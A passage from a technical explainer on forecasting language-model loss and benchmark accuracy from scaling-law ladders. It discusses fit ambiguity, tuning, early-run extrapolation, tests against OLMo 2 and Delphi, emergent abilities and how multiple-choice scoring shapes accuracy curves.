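The interval is already noticeable at 10^21 FLOPs, because the best split at that budget uses a model with 4.7 billion parameters and the largest model in the ladder has 1 billion. At 10^23 FLOPs, the interval is too wide for a useful accuracy forecast on a steep benchmark. If the illustrative benchmark with k = 20 had its midpoint at 2.15 nats, losses of 2.23 and 2.00 would correspond to accuracies of 17% and 95%.

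Much of the forecast interval's width comes from uncertainty in the irreducible loss, E. The bootstrap interval for E ran from 1.11 to 1.87 around an estimate of 1.65, extending further below the estimate than above it, as the forecast interval does. Fixing both exponents at 0.22 and refitting only the other three constants narrowed the interval for E from 0.76 to about 0.06 wide. However, the narrower interval leaves out any uncertainty about the exponents. If their true values are different, the forecast will be wrong and the interval won't reflect the error.

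All three measured errors were much smaller than these intervals would allow. The intervals may be too wide, but three targets are too few to tell, particularly as two of them depend on the same law. The targets also had a different ratio of tokens to parameters, since the 7-billion-parameter models saw about 800 tokens per parameter, far more than the best split. The intervals could also be too narrow. Each group of five points comes from a single training run, so the 35 points are not independent, and this kind of bootstrap cannot detect an error in the formula itself.

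### Curves that fit the ladder equally well

A ladder can leave the forecast open even when the law fits it almost perfectly. Take two invented curves, with compute C in multiples of the smallest run:

Curve A: L = 1.7 + 1.2 × C^(−0.15)

Curve B: L = 1.5 + 1.4 × C^(−0.121)

Curves A and B both give a loss of 2.90 at C = 1 and 2.30 at C = 100, and between those points they never differ by more than 0.01 nats, which ordinary noise between runs could hide. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, curve A gives 1.96 and curve B gives 1.90, a difference of almost 3%. Curve B reaches 1.96 with about a third of the compute that curve A needs. The curves look the same over the range of the ladder because curve B's slower decline offsets its lower irreducible loss.

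Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how large this effect is on real ladders. They used four from the literature: Delphi, Meta's ladder for Llama 3, the one from Krajewski and colleagues, and a reconstruction of the data behind Chinchilla. For each ladder they went through these steps:

1. They fitted the five constants of L(N,D) in the standard way. An optimiser starts from each of 3,125 initial guesses and adjusts the constants until the fit stops improving, and the forecaster keeps the best result.
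2. They recorded the fitting error, a single number that summarises how far the curve is from the observed losses.
3. They searched for other sets of constants whose fitting error was the same or lower. By the forecaster's own criterion, each of these is at least as good as the standard result.
4. Among these curves, they picked the ones with the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the ladder's largest compute.
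5. They compared how much compute the two curves require to reach the same target loss.

The answers differed by a factor of 14 on the ladder with the best agreement and by a factor of 146 on the one with the worst. The search in the third and fourth steps was not exhaustive, so the true ranges are at least this wide.

These large factors correspond to much smaller differences in loss. With the earlier round numbers (an irreducible loss of 1.7, a final loss of 2.0 and an exponent of 0.15), a 14-fold range centred on the forecast corresponds to about 3% of the loss in either direction, and a 146-fold range to about 5% below and 7% above. The conversion is rough because each ladder has its own constants, but it suggests that the ambiguity is about as large as the bootstrap intervals.

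Part of the range comes from poor optimisation. Mlodozeniec and Frei calculated that the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible value, so a better optimiser would have ruled out some of the rival curves. Starting the optimiser from more initial guesses usually narrowed the range, although on the Llama 3 ladder a grid of 32 guesses gave a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

But better optimisation does not remove the problem. On a synthetic ladder with a simpler, three-constant law, the researchers found two curves whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the lowest possible. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

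They could guarantee that result because they replaced the usual optimiser with a branch-and-bound search. The search divides the possible constants into boxes, calculates the lowest fitting error any point in a box could have, and discards the boxes that can't contain a good fit. It keeps splitting the remaining boxes until it can bound the highest and lowest forecasts. For a law with three constants, each bound took less than a minute. With five constants and a strict tolerance, the calculation exceeded the researchers' computing limit, so they used the less thorough search on the four real ladders.

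This kind of range includes the most extreme curves that the data don't rule out. It isn't a confidence interval, because the method doesn't imply that those curves are as probable as the ones in the middle. Delphi is one of the four ladders, so the standard fit left its forecast uncertain by a factor of at least 14 in compute, but Marin's own forecast was nearly exact. Marin may have used a procedure that constrained the constants better, or it may have picked the right curve by luck.

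### Poorly tuned small models

So far we have treated noise as the only source of error in the ladder's losses. A ladder model can also have a higher loss than its size requires because the developer chose poor hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate and the batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment).

Lourie and colleagues tested how much this matters by fitting scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and extrapolating to 268 million. They varied only the number of hyperparameter configurations they tried at each size:

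- With 4 configurations, no scaling law was visible.
- With 16, the law was still too obscured by noise for a reliable estimate.
- With 64, it was clearly visible, but the extrapolation was imprecise.
- With 256, the law was accurate.

Small models need the longest search because few configurations work well for them. Of the configurations the researchers drew at random, 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tries the same small number of configurations at every model size will therefore tend to leave the smallest models furthest from their best loss.

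The effect on the forecast depends on which model is badly tuned. In an invented ladder of two models that follows curve A, the losses are 2.90 and 2.30, and the true loss of a target another 100 times larger is 2.00. The forecaster knows the irreducible loss of 1.7 and extrapolates the reducible part. If poor tuning raises the smaller model's loss by 2%, the decline looks too steep and the forecast is 0.7% too low. If it raises the larger model's loss by 2%, the forecast is 2.4% too high. Poor tuning of the larger model causes an error more than three times as large, but poor tuning of the smaller model is more likely because small models are harder to tune.

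Trying more configurations takes fairly little compute at these sizes. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, if the number of tokens grows in proportion to the model. Even so, careful tuning did not make long extrapolations reliable. Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, and the resulting laws agreed near the data but had very different values of E.

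The disagreement over E can even reverse a comparison. The same researchers compared two versions of the transformer, one of which was worse at every size they tested. That version appeared to become the better one at larger sizes if each version had its own E, but not if both shared one. They therefore recommend comparing the laws' predictions near the sizes tested instead of far beyond them.

### Do other predictors do better than a scaling law?

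A fitted scaling law predicts loss using only model size and training length. Li and Liu (2026) tested predictors that also use hyperparameters in *Meta Models*. Their main predictor was TabPFN, a general-purpose model for tables, which takes past training runs as example rows and predicts the loss of a new run. They compared it with a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned for this task, XGBoost (a standard method based on decision trees), and a fitted scaling law.

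On a collection of Marin runs, the average error for models larger than any of the examples was 0.018 nats for TabPFN, 0.019 for the language model, 0.021 for the law and 0.036 for XGBoost. On a second collection, StepLaw, all four averaged between 0.020 and 0.026. An error of 0.02 nats is 1% of a loss of 2.0. The more elaborate predictors therefore gained little over the law on these larger models.

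They gained much more when the training data varied. On DataDecide, a collection of models trained on different data mixtures, TabPFN's average error was 0.018 nats and the law's was 0.110, presumably because a formula in N and D has no term for the data mixture.

On Delphi, Li and Liu compared how well the predictors could choose hyperparameters. The project had completed 3,737 small training runs with different settings. Li and Liu hid all the results for one combination of model width, batch size and training length, and had each predictor use the remaining results to pick the most promising configuration. On average, TabPFN's choices had a loss 0.004 nats above the best measured loss, compared with 0.025 for XGBoost's. A developer with a large archive of similar runs could use such a predictor to find good settings for the ladder without repeating the full search, but this would not remove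 the uncertainty about E.

### Forecasts from the early part of a run

A developer can also wait until the run has started and extrapolate from that run's loss curve, but changes in the learning rate make this difficult. In Delphi's schedule, the learning rate rises over the first 10% of training, stays constant, and then falls to zero over the last 20%. A high rate tends to make each adjustment overshoot, which is why mid-run losses are higher than the losses of finished models. When the rate falls, the loss drops faster than before.

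A forecast that extends the curve from the constant phase misses this drop and is too high. If the drop takes the loss 0.05 nats below the earlier trend and the run ends at 2.0 nats, the forecast is 2.5% too high.

The drop in learning rate matters for ladder models too. Lourie and colleagues found that lowering the rate at the end of each small run reduced the squared error of their extrapolation by 98%, which makes the typical error about seven times smaller. Merrill and colleagues lowered the rate to zero at five points in each run and reset it after each one, which gave them five finished losses per run.

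Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested forecasts on 682 real training runs. They showed each forecaster the first 20% of a run and asked for the rest of the curve. Their skill score compares the forecaster's average error with that of a naive forecast that repeats the last observed value. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one only as accurate as the naive forecast scores 0.

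On smooth loss curves, the best method that used only the curve scored 0.62. The best language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also read the run's settings, description and code, and scored 0.66, so its error was still about a third of the naive error.

The score can't be converted directly into a percentage of the loss, but the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues allows a rough estimate. With their constants for Chinchilla, the loss over the rest of training would average 0.07 nats below its value at the 20% mark. A third of that is a little over 0.02 nats, or about 1% of the loss. This estimate ignores the learning-rate schedule, and a late drop in the learning rate would make the naive error larger and probably the remaining error too.

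When Zhao and colleagues added related runs to the prompt, the forecast error on loss curves fell by 39%. Part of the gain may come from finished runs with the same schedule, which include the late drop in loss that the new run hasn't reached yet.

The researchers also trained a set of runs in which a code change took effect only after the first 20% of training. Given a description of the change, the two strongest language models ordered all 36 pairs of runs correctly, while picking the run that was ahead at the 20% mark was right 46% of the time. But on sparsely logged public runs, every method lost most of its skill, and none could reliably predict which runs would fail.

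Data from the early part of a run can also improve a forecast from a ladder. On seven larger Delphi runs, Li and Liu found that adding the first 20% of each run to TabPFN's examples reduced its average error on the rest of the curve by 56%, although the benefit varied between runs.

They also forecast the loss of Marin's "Hero Run" before it had finished. The run trains a mixture-of-experts model that activates about 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token. They fixed the forecast in August 2026, using four smaller runs and the first 4% of the large one. Over the next 14 measurements, its average error was 0.022 nats, compared with 0.058 for Marin's own scaling law. Without the first 4%, TabPFN's error would have been 0.079, worse than the law's. These measurements stop at 15% of the run, so they don't show which forecast of the final loss is better.

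### Error and extrapolation distance

The table below lists the cases where the extrapolation distance is known. Distance is the compute of the target divided by the compute of the largest run in the fit. For the Olmo models, the ratios are approximate and use compute = 6 × N × D. The last measured case, the task-loss forecast for ARC-Challenge by Bhagia and colleagues, missed by far more than any of the general-loss forecasts, even though it extrapolated over a shorter distance. A forecaster who uses task loss for the first step should therefore not expect to be as accurate as Marin was on general text.

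Among the forecasts of general loss, the longest extrapolation had the largest error, but four cases are too few to establish a trend. The intervals are better evidence that longer extrapolations are less reliable, because they come from one ladder and widen steadily. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a page on forecasts for a later stage of Delphi's training, lets readers remove the largest models from the fit. It describes how the predictions get worse and then collapse as the ladder's range shrinks.

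| Forecast | Compute ratio | Error or uncertainty in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo Hybrid, 7 billion parameters | 240 | 0.28% (measured) |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 260 | 0.28% (measured) |
| Delphi, 25 billion parameters | 300 | within 0.2% (measured) |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 1,100 | 1.69% (measured) |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters, task loss on ARC-Challenge | 190 | 9.4% (measured) |
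| Olmo 3 ladder, 10^22 FLOPs | 10 | −4.3% to +2.2% (95% interval) |
| Olmo 3 ladder, 10^23 FLOPs | 100 | −7.0% to +3.7% (95% interval) |
| Four ladders, narrowest range of equally good fits | 300 | about ±3% (converted from a factor of 14 in compute) |
| Four ladders, widest range of equally good fits | 300 | about −5% to +7% (converted from a factor of 146) |

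## What happened when forecasts were checked against larger models?

Complete two-step forecasts differed from the scores of larger models by 0.3 to about 24 percentage points. The smallest error was on a multiple-choice test where the best ladder models already scored above chance, and the largest was on grade-school maths problems, where almost all the ladder models scored close to zero.

### The Llama 3 forecast

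Meta predicted the ARC Challenge score of its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in an early test of the method on a frontier model. The company reported that the prediction was only slightly too low.

The result was encouraging, but it covered only one benchmark and one target, so it is hard to tell whether the forecast was accurate by chance. Bhagia and colleagues also point out that Meta's method covered only compute-optimal models, whose size and amount of training data are chosen to get the lowest loss from a given amount of compute. Most recent models are smaller than compute-optimal ones and are trained for much longer.

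### Eight benchmarks and two targets

Bhagia and colleagues tested the method on eight benchmarks, with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models as targets. Training their 16 ladder models took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOPs, which is 3.2% of the compute used to train the smaller target and 1.3% of that used to train the larger one.

The researchers took the target models' scores at the end of the main pretraining stage, before a second stage on other data. The 7-billion-parameter run had stopped before its learning-rate schedule ended. To compare it fairly with the finished ladder models, they trained it on 50 billion more tokens while lowering the rate.

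The table shows the results for the 13-billion-parameter model. The last two columns split each accuracy error into the part from the predicted loss and the part from the curve. They follow from the published errors of the two steps and may not add up exactly because of rounding. A plus sign means the prediction was too high.

| Benchmark | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Error in task loss | Points from the loss | Points from the curve |
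|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.3% | 51.6% | +0.2% | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| PIQA | 82.1% | 83.0% | −2.7% | +1.3 | −2.2 |
| Social IQa | 59.9% | 61.6% | +3.6% | −3.5 | +1.8 |
| HellaSwag | 85.3% | 83.2% | −1.2% | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 74.1% | −18.5% | +5.9 | −2.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.9% | 48.6% | +0.9% | −0.8 | −2.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.2% | 87.2% | +16.0% | −4.8 | −5.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.7% | 63.8% | +9.4% | −7.6 | −3.5 |

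On the first four benchmarks, the forecasts for both targets were within about 2 points. The paper claims an error of at most 2 points, but the error on HellaSwag was slightly larger. On the other four benchmarks, the average error was 6.9 points. Over all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 points for the larger one.

These errors are easier to judge against the rise in accuracy being forecast. The published noise figures imply that the largest ladder model scored about 36% on MMLU and 40% on ARC-Challenge. The forecasts predicted nearly all of the roughly 16-point rise from those scores on MMLU, but only about half of the 24-point rise on ARC-Challenge.

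All of these are ranked-classification scores, so a developer can't use a good MMLU forecast here to predict the model's score in the multiple-choice format.

### Which step caused the error?

MMLU is the strongest result because both steps were accurate for both models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the predicted task loss was 1.3% too high, which lowered the accuracy forecast by about 0.8 points. The curve had a relative error of 0.3%, or less than 0.2 points, and the final forecast missed by 0.6 points. For the larger model, the errors were 0.2% in the loss and 0.5% in the curve.

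The forecasts for Social IQa and PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, are weaker evidence because the errors of the two steps partly cancelled each other out.

CommonsenseQA had the largest loss error in the table, but its curve is so flat that an 18.5% error moved the forecast by only 5.9 points. The loss error on ARC-Challenge was half as large but moved the forecast further. HellaSwag has the steepest curve of the eight benchmarks, and a loss error as large as the one on ARC-Challenge would have lowered its forecast by more than 11 points. The HellaSwag forecast was good because the loss prediction was within about 1%.

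The loss formula's fitting error on the ladder models was a poor guide to which loss predictions would be wrong. That error averaged between 0.2% and 1.2%, depending on the benchmark. For ARC-Challenge it averaged 0.48%, but the prediction error for the 13-billion-parameter target was about 20 times as large. Across the eight benchmarks, the task-loss predictions were off by an average of 5.2% for the smaller target and 6.6% for the larger one.

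The curve was too low on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA for both targets. Bhagia and colleagues attribute this to the ladder models being too small to show how steeply accuracy rises further up the curve. On OpenBookQA, the low curve accounts for most of the error, since the loss forecasts were off by only 1.3% for the smaller target and 0.9% for the larger one.

### Does noise explain the bad forecasts?

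The researchers' main explanation is that some benchmarks are noisier than others. They expected a forecast to fail if the task loss or the accuracy fluctuated a lot between checkpoints, or if the ladder models scored at chance.

The fluctuation in task loss between checkpoints was a good warning sign. The four benchmarks with the noisiest task loss were the four with the bad forecasts. The standard deviation of their task loss was between 0.34% and 0.66% of the loss, and between 0.09% and 0.26% for the other four.

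Noise is a less convincing explanation. On ARC-Challenge, the loss fluctuated by only 0.40% between checkpoints, and the researchers averaged five checkpoints before fitting. Extrapolation can magnify small errors in the ladder, but here it would have to magnify them more than twentyfold.

The choice of loss seems to have been part of the problem. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced the task loss with the loss on general web text, the error for the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 11.1 to about 2.5 points on ARC-Challenge and from 10.0 to about 1.7 on ARC-Easy. The questions and the target's scores were the same, so noise in those scores can't have caused the original errors. The loss formula probably fits the loss on ARC's correct answers poorly at the targets' scale.

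A simpler formula with training compute as its only input also did better on ARC, reducing the task-loss error from 9.4% to 3.5% on ARC-Challenge and from 16.0% to 7.0% on ARC-Easy. But both changes made the MMLU forecasts worse. The forecast based on web-text loss was off by about 2.6 points, and the compute-only formula raised the task-loss error from 0.2% to 5.2%.

The main results leave out two further benchmarks, BoolQ and Winogrande, because accuracy on them did not rise steadily within the ladder. Excluding them was reasonable, since a forecaster can make that check in advance, but the average errors therefore cover only benchmarks that passed it. The researchers still ran the method on both for the smaller target, and the relative errors in accuracy were 1.8% on BoolQ and 8.9% on Winogrande. The BoolQ error was small because an 11.4% error in the task loss and a 4.3% error in the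 curve offset each other.

### Choices made after the scores were known

Bhagia and colleagues compared several versions of their method on the same two targets. They say they kept the task loss because it predicted MMLU best. The table below shows how much this choice mattered for the 13-billion-parameter model. The errors are in percentage points, converted from the published relative errors.

| Version of the method | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA |
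|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss on the correct answer (main method) | 0.3 | 2.1 | 11.1 | 3.7 |
| Loss over all answer options | 10.4 | 8.7 | 12.4 | 0.1 |
| Loss on general web text | 2.6 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Both steps merged into one formula | 3.7 | 0.7 | 14.4 | 2.3 |

No version of the method was best on every benchmark. A developer who had to pick one before seeing the target's scores could have had an MMLU error anywhere from 0.3 to 10.4 points. The reported error of 0.3 points therefore probably understates the method's error on a new model. A fairer test would keep the main method unchanged and apply it to a third target.

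Shrinking the ladder to only 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute raised the relative error on MMLU from 1.3% to about 12%, or roughly 6 points of accuracy. Adding larger models to the ladder improved the forecasts more than training the existing ones for longer. On the two ARC benchmarks, the errors were slightly smaller with less ladder compute, which suggests that too little data was not the only problem.

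### A ladder that scores near zero

In the OLMo 2 test, the largest ladder model already scored well above chance on the benchmarks with good forecasts. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested a much harder case in an appendix to their work on giving small models partial help. They applied the two-step method to GSM8K using ten Delphi models, one at each compute budget. The largest model scores 25.9%, but the models below 10^22 FLOPs score at most 2%.

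The researchers followed the procedure Marin had used for its own forecasts, which relies on two formulas. The first predicts task loss, which is the number of bits per byte a model needs for the worked solution to a problem, averaged over the problems. It is a power law in training compute plus an irreducible loss. The second converts task loss to accuracy using a sigmoid that runs from 0 to 100%. The researchers fitted both formulas to the smallest models, predicted the results of the larger ones, and repeated this with progressively larger models added to the fit.

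The largest model scores 25.9%, but the forecasts for it were between about 2% and 10%, or 16 to 24 points too low, however many of the smaller models were used. Fitting accuracy directly to compute gave errors of 12 to 13 points on a slightly larger set of Delphi models, so forecasting the loss first brought no improvement.

The second step failed. The first formula could extrapolate a trend in the task loss, but the second was fitted only to scores near zero, which did not show at what loss accuracy would start to rise. A better loss forecast would not have helped, because the fitted curve predicted near-zero accuracy at any loss the target model was likely to reach.

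### Anchoring the curve with outside models

Marin expected this problem and fitted its curve to models from outside the ladder. This approach draws on *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), which proposed studying scaling with existing public models instead of training a new series. The idea is that a few underlying abilities explain most of the models' benchmark scores and grow in proportion to the logarithm of compute, even though models from different developers turn compute into ability with different efficiency.

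Marin used the outside models to make forecasts for MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. The first step predicts the log-probabilities of the answer choices for MMLU, and bits per byte for the other two. The evaluation suite includes models from the Qwen 3, Llama 2, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families, and an earlier 8-billion-parameter model from Marin.

In its description of the largest Delphi model, Marin reports that the general loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, but not how close the benchmark forecasts came. The best evidence on the accuracy of benchmark forecasts comes from the second half of the GSM8K experiment, in which Van Adrichem and colleagues added Marin's eleven outside models to the data for the accuracy curve and repeated the forecasts.

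This time the sigmoid in the second step fitted well, and the errors came from the first step. When the researchers held out enough of the larger Delphi models, the predicted bits-per-byte values were inaccurate, which made the accuracy forecasts poor. They describe accuracy as very sensitive to even small errors in bits-per-byte.

The target's position on the curve explains much of this. At an accuracy of 25.9%, the slope of a sigmoid that runs from 0 to 100% is 4 × 0.259 × 0.741, or 77%, of its maximum, so errors in the loss have a large effect on the predicted accuracy. The curve also steepens from there as the loss falls, so a loss forecast that is too low causes a larger error in accuracy than one that is too high by the same amount.

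On the illustrative benchmark with k = 20 and a midpoint of 2.0 nats, a model that scores 25.9% has a loss of 2.05 nats, and each 1% error in loss changes its predicted accuracy by about 8 points. On a curve as flat as HellaSwag's but running from 0 to 100%, the change would be only about 2 points. The steepness of the GSM8K curve may be between these two or outside that range, but the researchers' description fits the steeper curve better.

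Even measuring the loss of a finished model can introduce an error of this size. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared their bits-per-byte values for the ten Delphi models with those Marin had reported. The values differed by 0.84% on average and by 2.09% at most, because the teams used different subsets of the problems and slightly different prompts. The researchers call this close agreement, and it is close enough for most purposes. On the illustrative benchmark, however, an error of 0.84% would put the forecast for a model that scores 25.9% anywhere from 20% to 33%, and an error of 2.09% would widen the range to 13% to 45%.

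Such differences cancel if they affect every model equally, as does any error that the predicted loss and the midpoint share. They may not cancel if a forecaster combines measurements from different sources, for example by taking the curve from another team's published results and the task losses from their own.

These results may not carry over to Marin's other two benchmarks. If the MMLU curve for Delphi is as flat as the one Bhagia and colleagues fitted, a 2% error in the task loss would move the forecast by only about 1 point. But Marin used a different measure for the first step, so the sensitivity could be quite different. HumanEval is probably closer to GSM8K, since a model has to write a whole program and can't score by guessing.

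The method also depends on having a proper ladder of models. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the bits-per-byte formula to four families of released chat models, such as Qwen2.5, and found much less regular trends than for Delphi. In three of the four families, the data could not determine the irreducible loss, and the fitted value fell to zero, the lowest value allowed. Each family has only five or six models, and developers don't design such families to share a single training recipe.

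### Predicting a model better than any that exists

Delphi's forecasts could be checked against outside models because its largest model, which Marin trained with 10^23 FLOPs, is small by current standards. Several public models already scored higher on GSM8K, so they covered the part of the curve that the Delphi models had not reached.

A developer whose next model will be better than every existing one has no such anchors, because no public model has yet reached the accuracy in question on a new capability. Van Adrichem and colleagues stress that assuming these anchors are available is unrealistic for a frontier run larger than any public base model.

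Two invented curves illustrate the problem. Both have a steepness of 20 per nat and a floor of zero, but curve A has a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint at 2.0 nats, while curve B has a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint at 2.035 nats.

| Loss (nats) | Accuracy on curve A | Accuracy on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2.15 | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| 2.10 | 11.9% | 10.7% |
| 2.00 | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| 1.90 | 88.1% | 46.8% |

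If the best existing model scores 5%, the curves differ by at most 0.2 points over the range with data, far less than the sampling error of a typical benchmark. At a loss of 1.90, they differ by more than 40 points. Near the floor, accuracy falls almost exponentially as loss rises, so lowering the ceiling has the same effect there as moving the midpoint to a slightly lower loss. Curve B's midpoint is at a higher loss than curve A's only to offset its lower ceiling. Testing more weak models would not help much, because they would all fall where the curves nearly coincide.

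Forecasters usually deal with this by fixing the ceiling at 100%, as van Adrichem and colleagues did, or by adding an artificial point there, as Bhagia and colleagues did. Either choice makes the forecast look more certain, but only by assuming something about scores that no model has reached. If some of the benchmark's questions have wrong answer keys, or need a skill that models can't learn from the training data, the true ceiling will be below 100%.

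A frontier developer may still be able to anchor its forecast with its own earlier models, as Meta did with its Llama 2 models. If the previous generation already scores 60% on a benchmark, it has passed the midpoint of a curve from 0 to 100%, and the developer only has to extrapolate the flatter upper part. If the previous generation scores 2%, the developer is in the same position as van Adrichem and colleagues were with the Delphi ladder alone.

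## Why is the curve from loss to accuracy so steep on some benchmarks?

The curve is steep partly because benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong, even though the model's probabilities change smoothly. Questions that are all about equally hard also make it steep. But in some experiments, performance still jumped when researchers used a continuous measure, and runs that differed only in their random seed ended up on opposite sides of the jump.

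### Answers that need every token right

Many benchmarks with written answers use exact-match scoring, which gives a point only if the model's answer is identical to the reference. The probability that a model writes a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the answer has n tokens and the average loss on them is ℓ nats, then

Acc ≈ exp(−nℓ)

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses the same relation with the loss of the whole answer in the exponent. The relation gives a benchmark's accuracy if the model samples its answers, only one answer counts as correct, and ℓ is about the same for every question.

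For a 100-token answer, a loss of 0.01 nats per token gives 37% accuracy, and a loss of 0.02 gives 14%. The extra 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over the answer, so accuracy falls by a factor of e, about 2.7.

An error of 0.01 nats is tiny compared with a general loss of 2.0 nats, but here it is as large as the answer's entire loss per token. The result is very different if the forecaster's error is a small percentage of ℓ. With a relative error ε, the accuracy becomes

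exp(−nℓ(1 + ε)) = Acc × Acc^ε

so it changes only by the factor Acc^ε, whatever the length of the answer. If ℓ is 3% higher than predicted, an accuracy of 50% becomes 49%, and one of 10% becomes 9.3%. The amplification factor is −Acc × ln(Acc), which never exceeds 0.37. That is lower than the midpoint factor of any of the eight multiple-choice curves that Bhagia and colleagues fitted.

Under exact-match scoring, an error in the loss forecast greatly changes the predicted accuracy only if the error in nats is large compared with the loss on the answer. Suppose a forecaster predicts a general loss of 2.0 nats, of which 0.30 are reducible, and the true value is 1% higher. If the loss on each answer token rises by the same 0.02 nats, accuracy falls from 37% to 5%. If it instead rises by 6.7%, in proportion to the reducible loss, accuracy falls only to 34%. A forecaster can check which assumption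 is closer by measuring both the general loss and the answer loss on the ladder models.

Under the first assumption, the steepness k corresponds to n, the number of correct tokens each answer needs. This is because a sigmoid with a floor of zero is approximately exp(−k(L − L0)) far below its midpoint, so k multiplies the loss as n does. A benchmark whose answers each need 20 correct tokens would have a k of about 20 per nat, as in the illustrative benchmark.

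The formula exaggerates the effect for worked solutions. On GSM8K, only the final number has to be right, and a model can reach it in many ways. If a reference solution had 100 tokens with a loss of 0.5 nats each, the formula would give an accuracy of exp(−50), or practically zero, even for a model that always solved the problem in its own words.

Tokens also differ in importance. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a measurement by Fang and colleagues in which 9% of tokens counted as key tokens. Perplexity on those tokens had a correlation of about −0.96 with task performance, and perplexity on the rest had almost none. Suppose only 9 of 100 tokens matter. An error of 0.01 nats on every token changes accuracy by about 9%. If the same total error of 1 nat falls entirely on the 9 tokens that matter, accuracy changes by a factor of 2.7, even though the average loss is the same.

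### Did the metric create the jump?

Some researchers have called an ability emergent if small models lacked it and larger ones had it, often with a sudden and unpredictable transition. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that scoring rules explain many of these apparent jumps. They kept the models' outputs fixed and changed only the metric. According to Quanta Magazine, they found that larger models got more and more of the digits right in addition problems, with no sudden jump.

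Exact-match scoring can hide this kind of progress. The table illustrates this for a sum with a five-digit answer, assuming independent errors.

| Accuracy on each digit | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 97% | 86% |

The first 20-point gain in per-digit accuracy adds 14 points to the exact-match score, and the next 20-point gain adds 42. For longer answers, the score stays near zero until per-digit accuracy is higher, and then rises faster.

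*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that this argument doesn't imply that exact match is a bad metric. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and a developer may have good reason to forecast how often the model gets the whole sum right.

Du and colleagues replied that some jumps do not depend on the metric. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested their checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. Scores on eight of the benchmarks improved from the start, but scores on the other four (MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese translation of GSM8K, and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions) stayed at chance until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then began to rise.

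They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones (1 for the right option and 0 for the others). The threshold still appeared on both measures. The Brier score improved at losses above 2.2, but was no better than 0.75, which a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. The weak models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without getting better at finding the right one.

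Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, evaluated 56 public models using a continuous measure based on the probability of the correct option relative to the other options. With this measure, the jump disappeared on a set of questions in Persian but remained on MMLU and on a set of arithmetic questions.

The metric therefore explains some jumps but not all. Du and colleagues describe the rise in accuracy below 2.2 nats as gradual, so their results are better evidence for a hidden starting point than for a steep climb. That threshold applies only to their data and tokenizer. Still, a forecaster whose ladder included only models with losses above it would have seen no sign of the coming rise, even on their continuous measures.

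### How wrong options decide the score

Multiple-choice scoring has a different problem, because the score depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, traces how much this matters in five model families and twelve benchmarks. Evaluators calculate the score on a question in four steps:

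1. They take the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written.
2. They convert it to a probability.
3. They divide that by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the correct answer's share.
4. They give the model a point if the correct answer has the largest share.

For each question, the researchers measured the correlation between compute and the result of each step across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, the correlation between compute and log-probability was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the third step, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and the fourth step weakened the correlations further. Much of the weakening therefore happened before answers were scored as right or wrong, and using the Brier score didn't reverse it.

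For example, one MMLU question asks the model to complete the sentence "The second law of thermodynamics tells us that heat doesn't flow from". The correct option is D, "cold to hot without external energy", and option C is "hot to cold without external energy". Wu and Lo averaged the probabilities that models trained with less than about 3 × 10^22 FLOPs gave each of the four options, and D's average was the lowest. They suggest that these models overlook the word "doesn't", since C would be correct without it. The first row of the table shows those averages, and the other three rows are invented.

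| Model | A | B | C | D (correct) | Loss on D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of small models | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 1.71 | 0 |
| Medium model | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Large model, misled by C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Large model, not misled | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 1 |

Both large models have a loss of 0.92 nats on the correct answer, but only one gets the question right. Even a perfect forecast of that loss would therefore not be enough to predict the score. A model is certain to be right only if it gives the correct answer more than half of the probability, because no other option can then have more.

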